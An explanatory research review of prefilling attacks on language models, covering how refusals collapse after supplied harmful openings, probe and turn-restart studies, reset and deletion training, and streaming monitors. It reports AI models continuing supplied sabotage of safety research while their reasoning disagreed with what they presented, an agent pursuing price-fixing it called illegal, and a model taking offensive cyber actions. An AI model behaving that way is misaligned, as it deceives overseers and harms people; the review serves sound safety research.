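Safety-trained models seldom write long harmful answers on their own, so researchers who want to study the middle of one usually supply the beginning. They place it in the model's turn and sample what comes next. They repeat this many times to estimate the prefix risk V at a point they choose.

Prefilling also has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older documentation page, recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing a format and keeping a character consistent in role play. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from most customers, starting with Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June. This prevents most users from starting a harmful answer for the model to continue, but it doesn't change what the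 model would do if it started one itself. It also makes that behaviour harder for outside researchers to measure.

Prefilling can reveal abilities that refusals hide. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) separately measures whether altered models can generate harmful answers, detect harmful requests and explain what is wrong with them. Some of these models refused almost everything that involved harmful content, even when asked only to detect it. The researchers used prefilling to get past the refusals and test whether the other abilities remained.

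The probability that a model produces a harmful answer by itself is the probability that it reaches a harmful prefix multiplied by the probability that it continues from there. Prefilling measures only the second probability. A model that starts a harmful answer to one request in 10,000 and always continues would fail every prefilling test, yet it would give a harmful answer only once in 10,000 requests. If users can supply the prefix themselves, the first probability becomes 1, and the risk equals the second.

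The result also depends on who wrote the opening. Anthropic took transcripts of coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut them just before that action, and let several models continue. Models tended to be more destructive when continuing their own transcripts. Anthropic attributes this to selection, since a transcript was included only if the model that wrote it had gone wrong at that point. To reduce the effect, it averaged over transcripts from different models. Openings from another source have a different problem, because the model might never have written them, and some recent models can tell that the text isn't theirs.

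### The same text, continued and judged

In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested how far into a harmful answer a model can still refuse. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests from four standard test sets, and it produced answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave other models the same requests along with the start of each answer, ranging in length from tens of tokens to 2,500. They tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

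The models refused nearly all of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench, one of the test sets, when no answer had been started for them. When the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, refusal rates fell below 10% in several models, including gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate still fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

The researchers counted a refusal if the next 50 tokens contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". This method misses cases where a model switches to harmless text without saying so, or stops a little later, so the figures may overstate how much harmful text followed. At least some of the continuations were real, including a published example in which Claude Sonnet 4 went on for more than 4,000 tokens.

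The most informative comparison used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B with 500 tokens of harmful text already in its response. In one condition, the model continued the text. In another, the researchers asked it whether its previous response was harmful and counted a yes as a refusal. The table also includes two methods that restart the model's turn. The last column shows how often the model wrongly objected under each method during ordinary answers to XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. All figures are percentages.

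| What followed the harmful opening | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma continued the text | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma judged the text | 99.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 98.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemma's turn restarted | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 | 6.2 |
| Turn restarted, probe read | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 0.4 |

Gemma refused in 0.4% of AdvBench cases when continuing harmful text. When it was asked to judge the same text, its judgement led to a refusal in 99.2% of cases. Missing text cannot explain the difference, so it must come from the question and the extra computation that the question prompted.

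When asked about harm, Gemma was clearly distinguishing between texts, since it flagged only 0.6% of its answers in one set of maths problems and 0.1% in another as harmful. But it also flagged about a fifth of the XSTest answers, and these false alarms suggest some bias towards answering yes.

Not every model recognises harm this well. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues disguised 50 AdvBench requests with four automated methods and had each model check its own answer every 25 tokens. The share of answers that passed every check was 0.5% for both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, 35% for Ministral-8B and 62.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures probably overstate the failures, because an answer that never became harmful would also pass every check. Even so, Qwen's figure is high enough to suggest that some models continue partly because they don't recognise the harm.

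The 500-token openings were also about as blatant as harmful text can be, and they followed requests that were harmful from the start. The experiment therefore does not show whether Gemma would recognise a harm that is visible only in the completed output.

### Restarting the model's turn

In a chat, special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Every answer in training, including every refusal, follows these tokens. Zhang and colleagues inserted them again in the middle of a harmful answer. The model then generates its next token at what looks like the start of a new answer, where safety training has its strongest effect, but with the harmful text already in its context.

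Their method copies the unfinished answer at regular intervals, inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original. For Gemma, this restored the refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens to between 79% and 94%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers could not insert the marker directly, so they added another model turn containing only the word "assistant". The refusal rate returned to at least 90% at every length they tested.

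To find out why re-inserting the marker works, researchers compared hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B during harmful and harmless answers. The two groups were mixed at the start of the answers. As the answers got longer, the groups separated clearly at the re-inserted marker but stayed mixed at the last token the model had written. This comparison used a two-dimensional projection, which can make groups look mixed even when a probe could separate them using the full hidden states. But probes on the full states also classified answers with over 99.5% accuracy at the marker, and did consistently worse at the last written token in every model family and at every layer.

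Almost any part of the marker worked well for this purpose, even the single word "assistant", while an inserted line break worked much less well. The extra position alone was therefore not enough. In a further test on one harmful answer from Gemma, features linked with refusal stayed near zero throughout the harmful text and then rose sharply at the marker. (The tool that extracted these features had been trained on Gemma's base model, so the match is imperfect.)

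The harmful answer may contribute less to the refusal after a marker than this account suggests. The original request remains in the context, and a model that restarts its turn might refuse that request as it would have at the start. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that almost any sufficiently strong interruption can have this effect. Replacing the hidden state at the start of the answer with one typical of harmful requests restored refusal in every case, but so did replacing it with one typical of harmless requests. Both replacements interrupted the continuation, and the model defaulted to refusing.

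The tests with disguised requests help to separate these possibilities, because the model had usually failed to refuse those requests at the beginning. Restarting the turn reduced successful attacks on Gemma from 76.5% to 19.5% on average. This suggests that the written text contributed to the refusals, since the request was the same. But checking every 25 tokens also gives the model many chances to refuse. If each check independently had a 10% chance of producing a refusal, 20 checks would produce at least one in 88% of answers, even if the text had no effect.

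Restarting the turn also depends on the model's trained refusals, and it left 31.5% of the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and 60% of those on Ministral-8B successful. When the researchers used a probe at the marker instead of waiting for a refusal, the figures fell to 5% and 2%. So the information needed to detect the attack was present at the marker in many cases where the model didn't use it to refuse.

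### Whether the signal fades

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Shallow to Deep* that compliant words overwrite the model's internal signal of malicious intent, which seems incompatible with the conclusion above. They call this process semantic representation decay. They trained a probe on Llama-2-7b-chat's hidden states at the end of each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions, and it distinguished the two groups with more than 98% accuracy. When they supplied a short compliant opening and applied the same probe to the following positions, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance.

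A probe can stop working even when the signal is still present. Suppose a probe reads a single number and classifies anything above zero as harmful. At the end of the request, harmful cases are at +2 and harmless ones at −2, so the probe is always right. If the compliant opening lowers every number by 5, harmful cases move to −3 and harmless ones to −7. The probe now classifies everything as harmless and scores 50%, although a new threshold at −5 would separate the groups perfectly. Zhou and colleagues also report that the groups merge in a two-dimensional projection, but that projection can leave out the dimension in which they differ.

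Their later work suggests that some of the original signal remains. They built a second probe using hidden states from throughout the answers, and used it to train a safer model. The resulting model was easier to attack when they left those examples out. By the middle of an answer, however, the second probe could be detecting the harmful text itself rather than the remaining signal.

As Kwon points out, later text cannot alter the hidden states over the request, so the information that a probe can read there remains available. However, the amount of that information that reaches the newest token can change.

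The two studies had largely consistent results on that narrower point. Zhang and colleagues also found that the last written token was a poor place to probe, even with probes trained on that kind of token, so the position at which Zhou and colleagues trained their probe probably explains only part of the drop. The choice of layer may explain some of the rest. Zhou and colleagues used the final layer, while Zhang and colleagues mostly used middle layers. The hidden state in the final layer mainly serves to predict the next token, and after a compliant opening that token may well be the same for a cake recipe as for weapon instructions.

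The training data could have made Zhang and colleagues' probes look better than they were. All the harmful texts came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless ones came from two public collections of conversations, so a probe might have learned to recognise that model's style. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the probes also caught harmful answers that each tested model had itself written in response to disguised requests. Their low false-alarm rate on XSTest suggests that they weren't just reacting to sensitive subjects either.

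Zhou and colleagues' probe had an easier task than its 98% result might suggest, because AdvBench requests differ from everyday instructions in wording as well as harmfulness. Kwon trained a similar probe on AdvBench, and its average score fell from 0.97 on AdvBench requests to 0.49 on unsafe requests phrased differently.

In both studies, the signal most plausibly remains in the context, but little of it reaches the state from which the model chooses its next word. The re-inserted marker seems to gather that signal again.

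### Harmful actions already begun

Newer tests apply prefilling to agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. These tests supply earlier actions instead of the opening of an answer. In one such test, described in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a separate model to write realistic records of an AI research agent sabotaging safety work, including the agent's reasoning. AISI cut these records off at various points and gave them to Claude models as their own history. A model could then expose and correct the sabotage, or continue it.

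Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI found no case of these models starting sabotage when it gave them similar tasks with no sabotage in the history. So a model can continue a harmful action even if it has not been seen to start one. These rates are far below those that Zhang and colleagues found for harmful text.

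AISI repeated the test with newer methods for Anthropic's June system card. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, against 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 2% between the two rounds, so comparisons are safer within a round than between them. Anthropic also found in its own tests that Mythos 5 continued misaligned actions it was given more readily than other recent Claude models did, though it did not consider this wholly new or actively dangerous.

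AISI gives several reasons why this matters outside a test. One model may take over a task that another has begun badly. A small misstep may grow into a larger one, or a user's intentions may become clear only halfway through. But AISI found that all the models could distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to, so they may behave differently in real use.

In some of these cases, the models probably noticed the harm. When Mythos 5 continued sabotage from a history that included reasoning, its own reasoning disagreed with what it presented to users 69% of the time. The figure was 68% for Mythos Preview in the second round and zero for Opus 4.8. The disagreements AISI counted in its first round were cases in which a model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign. Some of this concealment may have been imitation, since the supplied history already contained hidden intentions.

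Other cases involved no supplied text. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business in which only the most profitable agents would stay in operation. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then pursued it anyway. It partly justified its misconduct by noting that the customers were simulated.

Anthropic examined a similar justification after its models took misaligned actions in cybersecurity exercises. In one exercise, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. It never stopped trying to solve the exercise, which suggests that an unfinished task can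 sustain harmful behaviour much as an unfinished text can.

### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation for why models continue harmful text is that they learn to write coherently. In ordinary text, a paragraph of instructions usually leads to more instructions, which is an example of the autoregressive consistency that Lyu and colleagues describe. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to finish a harmful sentence before declining is consistent with this explanation.

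Kwon's experiments provide more direct support. In a small base model with no safety training, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of an answer to its supplied opening. The share of continuations with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Since a base model has no trained refusal for the opening to suppress, the effect must come largely from the ordinary way models use earlier text. Kwon found a small additional effect that seemed specific to safety training, but could not fully identify it.

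Coherence only partly explains why models continue harmful text, because an answer that begins with a refusal can still turn harmful. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a code-writing version of Qwen2.5 on harmful material and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For ten of these, the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.3 and 0.6. In nine of the ten, the answer started with a refusal and then turned harmful, and this also happened often when the initial probability was higher. The sample is small and the model had learned from harmful examples, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models, but it does show that fine-tuning can outweigh the tendency to stay consistent with an opening.

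Alternatively, the model may represent the harm but have learned no strong connection between that representation and its choice of words in the middle of an answer. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse just after the marker that opens its turn, so the connection could be strong there and weak elsewhere. This would explain why a probe at the re-inserted marker often detected harm when the model did not refuse. It would also explain a fine-tuning result from Zhang and colleagues. After they trained Gemma on harmful text, its probe still caught about 90% of harmful openings, although such training readily removes refusals.

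Kwon's results suggest that recognising harm has a weak influence on whether a model refuses, and that a strong compliant opening can overwhelm it. With such an opening, small models answered nearly every harmful request, even though a probe at the end of the request gave the ones they answered harm scores as high as those of requests they normally refused. With a weaker opening, 41 of 70 requests still led to refusals, and the probe's harm score predicted which ones somewhat better than chance (AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72).

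Kwon also strengthened the signal by adding the direction that represents harm to the hidden states across an attacked answer. Refusals on requests held back for testing rose from at most 7% to 42%, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. In a separate comparison, adding the signal to only the first half of a short answer worked as well as adding it throughout, but adding it to only the second half restored refusals in just 6% of cases. By that point, the model was apparently already set to continue the answer. The detailed experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the effects may not be the same size in large models.

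Another explanation is that the model infers what kind of speaker's words it is writing. Its training text comes from many kinds of people, and predicting what comes next often requires working out who is writing. Suppose the model initially gives a 1% chance to a speaker who complies with harmful requests, and such a speaker is 1,000 times as likely as a refusing one to open with a compliant sentence. After that sentence, the odds of a compliant speaker are 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. The model might then continue as that speaker would, even if it represents the text as harmful.

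A change of persona, meaning the character that a model presents, would explain why a few tokens have so much effect, but there is little direct evidence for it. AISI mentions it only as one way in which misaligned behaviour might persist. When the turn was restarted after 500 tokens of compliance, Gemma usually refused. This counts against a strong version of the explanation, because a changed persona should also comply in the next turn. However, Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 inserted complete harmful turns in the model's voice, which left no unfinished sentence to continue. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to these as Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. The need to finish a sentence cannot explain that, though a tendency to continue an unfinished task might.

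A model may continue harmful text to keep it coherent, or because it has inferred that the speaker is compliant. These explanations are hard to separate because a coherent continuation usually suits the person who seems to be writing. An experiment could keep the harmful text the same but attribute it to someone else, for instance by presenting it as a quotation for the model to extend. If the speaker matters, the model should refuse more often. A model that has inferred a compliant speaker should also become more willing to answer an unrelated harmful request later in the conversation, whereas the effect of coherence should end with the unfinished text.

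## Training models to take back what they have begun

Ordinary safety training contains almost no examples of an answer that goes wrong and then recovers, so researchers have written some and trained models on them. They disagree about what the model should do with the faulty text. Suppose a model has written three paragraphs of a biography, and the third contains a false accusation. The model could refuse to continue, which leaves the accusation on the page. It could discard everything and start again, which also loses two good paragraphs. Or it could replace only the accusation and continue, but then it has to identify where the accusation begins and ends.

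In each case the generation loop still only adds tokens. A model "discards" text by writing a special token, and the software around it then hides the earlier text from the user, but that text stays in the model's input.

### Turning to refusal partway through

Qi and colleagues, who coined the term "shallow safety alignment", built 256 training examples that each contain a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the request followed directly by the refusal. The other half of the time, the first k tokens of the harmful answer came before the refusal, with k drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The text can therefore switch from harmful instructions to "I cannot fulfill your request" in the middle of a sentence.

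Training minimised

0.2 × E[−log p(r | x, h_≤k)] + 0.8 × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

The harmful tokens h_≤k appear only to the right of the bar, as context, so the model learns what to write after them without learning to write them. The second term pairs ordinary instructions x′ with the model's own earlier responses y′ to keep its other behaviour the same.

The researchers applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after. In the suffix attack, an algorithm chooses a string of characters to add to the request to make the model comply. The sampling attack tries many sampling settings, such as different temperatures.

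| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 harmful tokens supplied | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 harmful tokens supplied | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

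The training slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in a general test of helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the training.

These are large improvements for 256 examples, but the supplied openings were no longer than the ones in training, and much longer ones might be harder to abandon. Also, every request in the examples was harmful, so a refusal was the right response whatever the opening contained. A model could do well by learning to refuse harmful requests at any point in a response, without learning to recognise harm in its own text. That would not help with the biography, where the request is innocent.

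### Discarding the draft

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to use a reset token. They used 1,367 pairs of responses about safety and 12,260 about general helpfulness.

Each safety pair consists of a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻ to the same request x. The researchers first cut y⁻ at random points until the classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled the part before the cut unsafe. They wanted this unsafe prefix, u, to be long enough to contain some sign of danger but short enough that the model would waste few tokens. In their example, a user asks where to hide cocaine at work, and u is "Maybe try hiding".

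In the supervised stage, the model minimises the following loss, where ρ is the reset token:

L = −E[log p(ρ, y⁺ | x, u)] − E[log p(y⁺ | x)]

The first term rewards the model for writing the reset token and then the safe response when it has already written an unsafe beginning, u. As in the training by Qi and colleagues, u is only context, so the loss does not reward the model for writing it. The second term is ordinary training on safe responses.

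Direct preference optimisation follows, using two kinds of pair. In the first, the model should prefer the sequence u, ρ, y⁺ to the complete unsafe response y⁻. In the second, it should prefer the safe response y⁺ to one that starts like y⁺, resets for no reason and then gives the unsafe response.

Some of the method's later behaviour may come from the design of these pairs. Preference optimisation depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses. In the first pair both responses begin with u, so its probability cancels:

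[log p(u | x) + log p(ρ, y⁺ | x, u)] − [log p(u | x) + log p(rest of y⁻ | x, u)]

This pair therefore teaches the model to reset after u but does not discourage u itself. In the second pair, the rejected response has both a needless reset and an unsafe ending, so the model can learn to avoid the unsafe ending and still reset too often. The researchers mention an alternative in which both responses end safely, which would penalise only the needless reset, but they did not try it.

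Llama-3-8B with resets gave harmful answers to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful test requests, or about 15. The abstract gives a baseline of 6.1% for the same model without resets, but the results table gives 5.2%, or 5.3% before preference training. The abstract's figure, which the version published at ICLR in 2025 repeats, is probably a mistake, since 6.1% is also the result for Gemma with resets. By the table's figures, resets cut Llama's rate of harmful answers by a factor of about 3.5, rather than the 4 implied by the abstract. Gemma's rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 10.8% to 6.1%. Llama Guard 2 both chose the training examples and judged these answers, so the models may have learned some patterns specific to that classifier.

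Nearly all of Llama's gain came from the preference stage. After supervised training alone, it reset on 0.2% of the test requests and still answered 4.8% harmfully. After preference training, it reset on 49.9%.

On the harmful requests, resets made users wait an extra second on average for the first token that stayed on the screen, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. On ordinary requests the models almost never reset, so the slowdown was negligible. An operator can lower the reset token's score before the model chooses each token. A small reduction of 5 removed most of the slowdown and left safety about the same.

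Resets also helped against attacks, though less reliably. AutoDAN, which wraps a request in a long role-play prompt, succeeded against Llama 84% of the time without resets and 37% with them. Llama reset in 84.5% of these attacks, leaving at most 15.5% that could have succeeded without a reset. In at least 21.5% of the attacks, then, Llama reset and still produced a harmful response. The request and the discarded draft both remain in the model's input, and the second attempt can go wrong as the first did. An operator could prevent this by returning a fixed refusal whenever the model resets.

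### Recognition or delayed refusal

In one of the paper's main examples, a user requests a manifesto urging union workers to use violence. The baseline model writes it, while the model with resets writes "Sure," then the reset token, and then asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

"Sure" is not harmful, so the signal for the reset must have come from the request. The word still mattered, because it showed that the model was about to comply, which made a harmful ending much more likely. The model therefore reset when the prefix risk was high but before the onset of any visible harm. This is better for the user than waiting for the harm to appear, but it shows only that the model recognised a request it should refuse, one word after it had started to answer.

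In a similar example, a user asked for a tutorial on fake news, and the model suggested that the user write it instead, then reset and refused properly. In another, the model had already refused and threatened to end the conversation before it reset and refused again. But when a user asked for a message threatening an actor who would not comply with sexual demands, the model wrote several sentences of threats and never reset.

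The paper's figures give a rough estimate of how common delayed refusals are. Llama reset on about 515 of the 1,033 requests, while the baseline model gave harmful answers to only about 54. Most resets therefore happened on requests that the baseline had handled safely. The comparison is imperfect because a model trained to reset may begin harmful answers more often.

The researchers ran a test that gives a better estimate, in which they lowered the reset token's score by 20. This divides the odds of a reset by nearly 500 million, so it should prevent almost all resets. The share of harmful answers only doubled, to about 3%, or roughly 31 answers. If the model always took its most probable token, as in the main tests, the text before each prevented reset was unchanged and stayed in the answer. If that text was harmful, the classifier should have counted the finished answer as harmful. On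 this reasoning, no more than about 31 of the 515 resets, or 6%, followed harmful text. The true share could be somewhat higher if the classifier missed some harmful text or didn't count harmful drafts that later turned into refusals.

The results for prefilling support the same conclusion. When the researchers supplied an agreeable opening such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that", Llama reset 98.9% of the time, and harmful answers fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. That opening contains no harm either. After supervised training alone, Llama still reset in 66.7% of these cases, although it almost never took back the harmful answers that it wrote by itself. It may have failed to reset on exactly those requests that it had not recognised as harmful.

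A test can show that a model recognises harm in its own text only if it pairs a harmless request with a draft that becomes harmful. The work on local replacement includes such a test.

### Replacing only the faulty part

In *BSAFE* (short for "backtracking for safety"), Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) object that a reset is wasteful when a model has written pages of good code and one offensive comment. They had Gemma-2-27B generate 128,000 questions with answers that start normally and then include harmful sentences, each followed by a harmless replacement. The questions were not supposed to be obviously harmful.

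A model trained on this data marks a fault with a special token, copies the faulty passage word for word to identify what to remove, then writes a second token and the replacement. Each safety policy has its own tokens, so an operator can turn corrections up or down for, say, medical information without affecting those for racism.

The test set has 100 answers that begin helpfully and then drift into the start of a toxic passage. Gemma-2-9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases with ordinary instruction training, 45% with training to reset, and 9% with BSAFE. The difference between the first two results could be chance, so reset training may have helped very little. Such a small effect would be expected if models mainly learn to reset in response to the request. However, the comparison favours BSAFE because its training data came from the same kind of generator as the test.

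Training on the BSAFE data did not noticeably change a model's scores on two sets of mathematics problems, but it made the model's answers to real users' requests worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) compared the model with an ordinary one on such requests, and a stronger model preferred the BSAFE model's answers only 28.2% of the time. The generated answers in the training data were generic and rather poor, and the model had learned to write like them.

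In the 2026 method, the researchers instead start with a good, safe answer and insert a harmful passage at a plausible point, so they know exactly where the fault is and how the text should continue. This raised the win rate to 49.4%, or about even. They also replaced the copying step with a command to delete the last X tokens, which saved about 73 tokens per correction.

In the next stage, the model learns from its own mistakes. It writes an answer, and another language model, the critic, checks it for violations and assigns a reward.

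| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a harmless answer without deleting anything | 1.0 |
| Deleted a violation and continued well | 1.0 |
| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in place | −1.0 |

Unlike the preference pairs for resets, this scheme directly penalises needless deletions. Suppose a passage is a violation with probability q, and the model always continues well after a deletion. The expected reward is q − 0.5(1 − q) for deleting the passage and (1 − q) − q for keeping it, so deletion has the higher expected reward when q is above 3/7 (about 43%). A good correction earns the same reward as a clean answer, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding the violation in the first place.

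Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, clearly helped only when the model had written the harmful text itself. When the researchers supplied harmful material after a harmless beginning, attacks on five models succeeded 3% to 6% of the time after supervised training on inserted passages, and reinforcement learning made no clear difference. When the models wrote their own answers to harmful requests, supervised training left 14% to 17% of the answers harmful, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 1% or 2%. Reinforcement learning with a similar reward but no deletions left 22% to 25% of the answers harmful.

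The trained models also relied on deletion much more than Llama had relied on resets. In one test, 1% of answers were harmful normally, 7% when the researchers blocked deletions only in the middle of the answer, and 18% when they blocked all deletions. So deletions in the middle prevented at least some harm, but more of the benefit seems to have come from other deletions, presumably those near the start. Even a deletion in the middle may respond to what the model is about to write rather than to harm it has already written.

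Training each model took about 800 GPU-hours, including 550 for reinforcement learning. The method also needs a reliable critic, though perhaps not an excellent one. With a critic that was 82% accurate in a validation test, instead of about 98%, the harmful share of the models' own answers rose only to between 2% and 4%.

### Private reasoning as a draft

If a reasoning model's reasoning is hidden from the user, the model can correct a mistake before it answers, without needing a special token to take something back. But it must first detect the mistake, and models tend to follow the reasoning they have already written.

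In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency by swapping reasoning between models. Without interference, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, answered 57.8% of harmful requests safely. The rate fell to 45.1% when the model's reasoning began with 200 words from the least safe model in the study, and rose to 71.2% when it began with 200 words from the safest model in the same family.

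The RECAP training method deliberately gives the model flawed reasoning to continue from. This reasoning leans towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model's reward depends only on its final answer. The training update excludes the supplied words, so the model is free to contradict them and does not learn to produce them.

After this training, the Llama model gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful requests that came with flawed reasoning, compared with 79.2% after the same reinforcement learning without the flawed examples. Safe answers to disguised requests with no supplied reasoning also rose, from 72.9% to 88.8%. The model refused fewer harmless requests, and its outputs were about as long as before. When every harmful request in training came with flawed reasoning, however, the model had no practice in starting well, and its safety scores were lower than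 when only some did.

In a harsher test, Peng and colleagues replaced all of the model's reasoning with flawed reasoning and let it write only the answer. It still answered safely 98.1% of the time. This suggests that the model can succeed by ignoring the reasoning and judging the request again, without finding the mistake in the reasoning. The training rewards judging the request again for both harmful and harmless requests.

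Mathematics offers a contrast because rereading the problem does not reveal the answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which training on flawed solutions raised accuracy after a misleading start from 19% to 24%, while accuracy on ordinary problems was 41% either way. Reinforcement learning on clean problems alone made the model slightly easier to mislead. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with RECAP, but the modest gain suggests that such training may help less with harms that the request does not reveal.

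Other methods put the correction into the training text. *AdvChain* (2025) fine-tunes models on reasoning that goes wrong and then recovers, to counter what it calls a snowball effect, in which a small early deviation grows with each step. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes two ways of repairing a model's unsafe reasoning. One rewrites the faulty parts, so the finished example contains no mistake to recover from. The other keeps the mistake and adds a self-check after it, which gives the model an example of recovery.

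RECAP uses flawed reasoning from other models, which stays the same even as the model's own mistakes change during training. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects the model's own mistakes as they happen. A streaming monitor, Qwen3Guard, checks the model's reasoning during training. When it marks two consecutive tokens as unsafe, the system stores the reasoning up to and including the first unsafe token. The model later continues from this point and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest entries first.

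On disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 95.1% of the time after Self-ReSET training and 80.2% after RECAP. The rates were closer for the DeepSeek-trained Llama model, at 94.6% and 93.0%. The Self-ReSET team ran both methods itself, on the same 3,000 requests.

The team also tested reasoning in which the harmful purpose enters gradually, with each step making the request seem less serious. Without safety training, neither of the two models ever recovered. Self-ReSET raised the share of safe answers to 23.5% for one and 37% for the other, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP. Even with Self-ReSET, both models failed in most cases, although a careful reader could have identified the requests as harmful.

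Private reasoning could help more with completed-output harms if the model wrote its whole answer there and then judged it. The model would have the same text as an outside judge, and no user would have seen the draft. None of these methods requires a complete draft, and a plan may not contain the harm. For example, a plan for four sentences of gardening advice would not show that their first letters spell a city. A full draft would roughly double the tokens spent on the answer. The model would also have to follow the corrected draft when writing the final answer, and answers do not always match the reasoning that precedes them.

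### What a model cannot take back

A deletion works only on text the user has not yet read. Many services display each token as soon as the model produces it, so Sel and colleagues propose holding back a short stretch of text. If the software holds back 50 tokens and the model deletes 80, the user has already seen 30 of them. Holding back more text protects the user better but delays the answer. It does not help when a model only refuses partway through, because that method leaves the harmful opening in the answer by design.

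Actions are harder to reverse than text. If an agent has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file, removing the command from the transcript does not undo the action. Private reasoning can prevent such an action if the model reconsiders before taking it. Afterwards, the model can only report what it did and repair the damage where possible. Learning to erase its mistakes from the record would make both harder.

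A model also cannot take back a harm it never recognises. Zhang, Chi and colleagues point out that unsafe text is often easy to identify afterwards, while invented facts and errors of reasoning may not be. The systems used to train the model have the same limit. Llama Guard 2 selected the unsafe prefixes for the reset token, a critic assigned the rewards for deletions, and Qwen3Guard found the unsafe reasoning for Self-ReSET. A critic that mistook a false accusation for a true one would penalise the model for deleting it.

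## Monitors that judge a text while it is being written

A service can run a streaming monitor alongside the model, so it does not have to rely on the model to catch its own mistakes. The monitor scores the unfinished answer as it grows and stops the answer when the score passes a threshold. Tests of these monitors also give evidence of how much of an answer a reader has to see before its harm is detectable. Published figures range from a few tokens to about a fifth of the answer, but nearly all come from answers to harmful requests.

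### Running an ordinary classifier on every prefix

The simplest monitor is a classifier trained on finished answers and rerun after each new token. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference* with three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and compared it with their own Streaming Content Monitor. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless answers flagged, then the percentage of harmful answers missed.

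| Parameters | Classifier run once, at the end | Same classifier run on every prefix | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2 / 5.5 | 12.4 / 9.4 | 3.9 / 4.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9 / 1.7 | 20.8 / 1.3 | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| 7 billion | 6.7 / 7.7 | 36.8 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 2.8 |

The main drawback of running the ordinary classifier on prefixes was false alarms. This is partly because false alarms add up over repeated checks, as refusals did when models restarted their turns. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the classifier would stop 33% of harmless 400-token answers. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower. The classifier was also trained only on complete texts, so it judges a fragment as if it were the whole text. An article on preventing burglary, for example, may contain a sentence that would be alarming if the article ended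 there.

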